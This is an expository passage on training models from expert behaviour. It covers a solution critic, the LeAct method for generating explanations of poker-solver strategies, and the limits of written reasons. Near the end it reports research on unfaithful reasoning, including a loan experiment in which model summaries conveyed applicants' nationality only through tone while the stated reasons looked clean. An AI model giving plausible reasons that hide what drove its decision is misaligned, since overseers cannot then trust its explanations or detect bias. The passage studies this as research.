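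After training, the critic can also choose between solutions and help find mistakes. When it chose the best of 16 solutions, accuracy was higher than with a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, rising from 90.4% to 93.0% for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. To test whether it could locate mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the critic's score. When the critic scored every token, the drop came within seven tokens of the change in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 32% by chance. However, the critic was trained on the same kind of errors, so it may be worse at finding the mistakes that models make on their own.

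### LeAct: reasons that make the move more predictable

R-AIRL needs the expert's written reasoning, which many experts don't provide. A poker solver, for example, calculates a strategy that is very hard to beat, but it outputs only a probability for each action, such as 60% for folding and 40% for calling. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write the missing reasons. It first fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on explanations written by stronger language models, to teach it the game and the format. Each round of training after that has four steps.

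1. The model sees a position and a rough description of the solver's strategy, such as "fold often; call sometimes; raise never". It writes eight explanations of why this is right.
2. The program gives each explanation to the model without the description of the strategy, and the model states its own probabilities for the actions. For comparison, the model also chooses several times using reasoning it wrote without knowing the solver's strategy.
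3. The program keeps up to two explanations that bring the model's probabilities closest to the solver's, provided that they beat the comparison.
4. The model trains to write the selected explanation followed by the solver's exact probabilities. It also trains to write the explanation from the rough description, which should improve the candidates in the next round.

The score in the third step is

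Δ = sum over actions y of π(y) · [log p(y, with the explanation) − log p(y, without it)]

where π is the solver's strategy and p the model's. Suppose the solver folds with probability 0.6 and calls with 0.4, while the model on its own gives 0.3 to folding and 0.5 to calling. An explanation that changes these to 0.55 and 0.4 scores 0.6 × log(0.55/0.3) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.27, so it is eligible. One that changes them to 0.2 and 0.6 scores −0.17, and the program discards it.

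Yang and colleagues compared LeAct with behaviour cloning and expert iteration. Behaviour cloning trains the model on the solver's probabilities without reasons. In expert iteration, the model reasons before it knows the answer and trains on the attempts whose answers come closest to the solver's. The table gives each trained model's exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain against it, so lower is better. Leduc is a simplified form of poker. The three-player version uses a related measure.

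| Game | Positions | Behaviour cloning | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, small | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc, medium | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, large | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Leduc, three players | 13,878 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

Behaviour cloning was better on the two smaller versions of Leduc, where the model could apparently memorise the solver's table. LeAct was much better on the other three games. It also did better than behaviour cloning at Flop Hold'em, which has about a billion positions. It won 0.06 big blinds per hand over 50,000 hands, with each deal played once from each seat.

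In a harder test, the models trained on medium Leduc with half the card ranks and played with the other half. LeAct's error was 0.72, compared with about 2.1 for both alternatives. Its reasons evidently helped with unfamiliar cards, but its error was still far higher than the 0.037 it achieved on the familiar deck.

The robotics results are less favourable than the paper's abstract suggests. The experts were other language models that had succeeded at stacking cubes with a simulated arm. On tasks with successful demonstrations, LeAct placed 35% of the cubes correctly in a typical attempt, down from 54% before its training rounds. It improved only when the researchers counted the best of 64 attempts, with 89% compared with 82%. The training would therefore help a robot that can try 64 times and identify its best attempt, but not one that has to succeed the first time.

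### Whose reason is it?

LeAct keeps an explanation if it helps the student predict the expert's move, even if it wasn't the expert's reason. In the three-move game, "A forces a win" and "A keeps the pieces mobile, which is worth more than a piece" would both raise the probability of A, so both could pass the filter. The second is the false rule that behaviour cloning learns from the same move.

The poker solver reached its strategy by calculation, so there is no true reason in words to recover. One of LeAct's successful explanations is that the player's card doesn't pair the board and the opponent's bet suggests a strong hand, but this reasoning was not part of the solver's calculation. The explanation may still be good, in the sense that a player who understood it would make similar decisions in similar positions. The test with unfamiliar cards is the best evidence that some of LeAct's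 explanations are good in this sense.

Yang and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they ran a version of LeAct on medium Leduc that trained on the model's own action probabilities instead of the solver's. Exploitability rose from 0.16 to 1.06, and 93.6% of the explanations repeated the solver's strategy. The prompts had not contained the exact probabilities, but the model had already learned many of them in earlier training. In the standard version, explanations that quoted none of the solver's numbers scored higher on average than those that did, so copying doesn't fully explain the scores. Choosing explanations by Δ also gave better play than choosing them at random, so the filter does find useful text, even if some of it is useful because it copies the solver.

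### Training on reasons in writing

The most direct remedy is to include reasons in the demonstrations. Ren and colleagues trained on the same final solutions with and without the exploratory work, and found that written reasoning can help a great deal. The text they used was the teacher's actual working, which is a different kind of evidence from an explanation that someone writes afterwards, knowing the answer.

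Much recent training material is of this later kind. For LeAct's initial training on Flop Hold'em, language models such as Claude Opus 4.6 received the cards and the solver's strategy and wrote 1,510 explanations. The researchers checked that each one referred to the right cards, but an explanation could pass this check and still give the wrong reasons for the strategy.

Training on explanations that merely sound right can be worse than training on none. In Liar's Dice, a model trained on the initial set of explanations, without LeAct's filter, had an exploitability of 0.44, compared with 0.018 for behaviour cloning without explanations. The initial set covered every position, so having a reason for every move wasn't enough for good play. The two models didn't have matched training, however, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference.

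A model's stated reasoning can also leave out what determined its answer. Yang and colleagues warn that an explanation can be plausible but have no causal link to the action, and cite two papers from 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In the loan experiment in *MONA*, the summaries conveyed the applicant's nationality only through their tone. Another model trained on those summaries as explanations would learn to associate tone with loans, and a person reading the summaries would see nothing wrong with the reasons given.

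LeAct offers some protection because its filter compares the student's choice with and without the explanation, and an explanation with no effect scores near zero. But the comparison shows only that the text influences the student, which biased wording can also do. The comparison also happens before the final training step, so the student's later explanations may not determine its later choices.

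People have the same trouble, as Samuel found with the checkers champions. Even an honest explanation can be wrong. If backgammon experts had explained why they slotted, researchers might have found the mistake sooner, but a program trained on the explanation would still have learned to slot.

### Costs, assumptions and checks

| Method | Main cost | What it assumes about the expert | How a false reason can show up |
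|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A model of where choices lead, and repeated planning | His mistakes follow a known pattern, such as random noise | The inferred goal predicts the wrong choices in new situations |
| R-AIRL | Written solutions, and a critic to train alongside the policy | His final answers are right | The critic's scores rise while accuracy doesn't |
| LeAct | Generating and testing many explanations | His actions are nearly optimal | The explanation doesn't help to predict his action |
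| Reasons from the expert | His time | He knows his reasons and reports them honestly | He makes the same choice when the stated reason no longer applies |

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* scores only the model's next step and doesn't constrain its reasoning. This avoids training the model on a false explanation, but it also leaves the reasoning unchecked.

Yang and colleagues say that training LeAct takes essentially the same compute as expert iteration, but for medium Leduc they estimate that a round of generating, scoring and training takes 36 GPU-hours, compared with 10 for expert iteration. That may still be little compared with the time an expert would need. At two minutes per move, a person would take about 1,570 hours to explain the moves in the same 47,040 positions.

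The expert's time is better spent where the record is ambiguous. If the driver in the tail-light example said he braked because of the car in front, the designers would know which sensor to add. Neither planning nor generated text could establish his reason from the drones' recordings.

An explanation is also easier to test than to obtain. A programmer can remove the forced win from the position without changing material or mobility, then ask the expert again. If he now takes the piece, the forced win was probably his reason. A solver can't explain its moves, but it can find moves for thousands of such altered positions, so a programmer could use it to test the explanations that a language model writes. LeAct tests each explanation only in the position it was written for, where a false reason can predict the move just as well as a true one.
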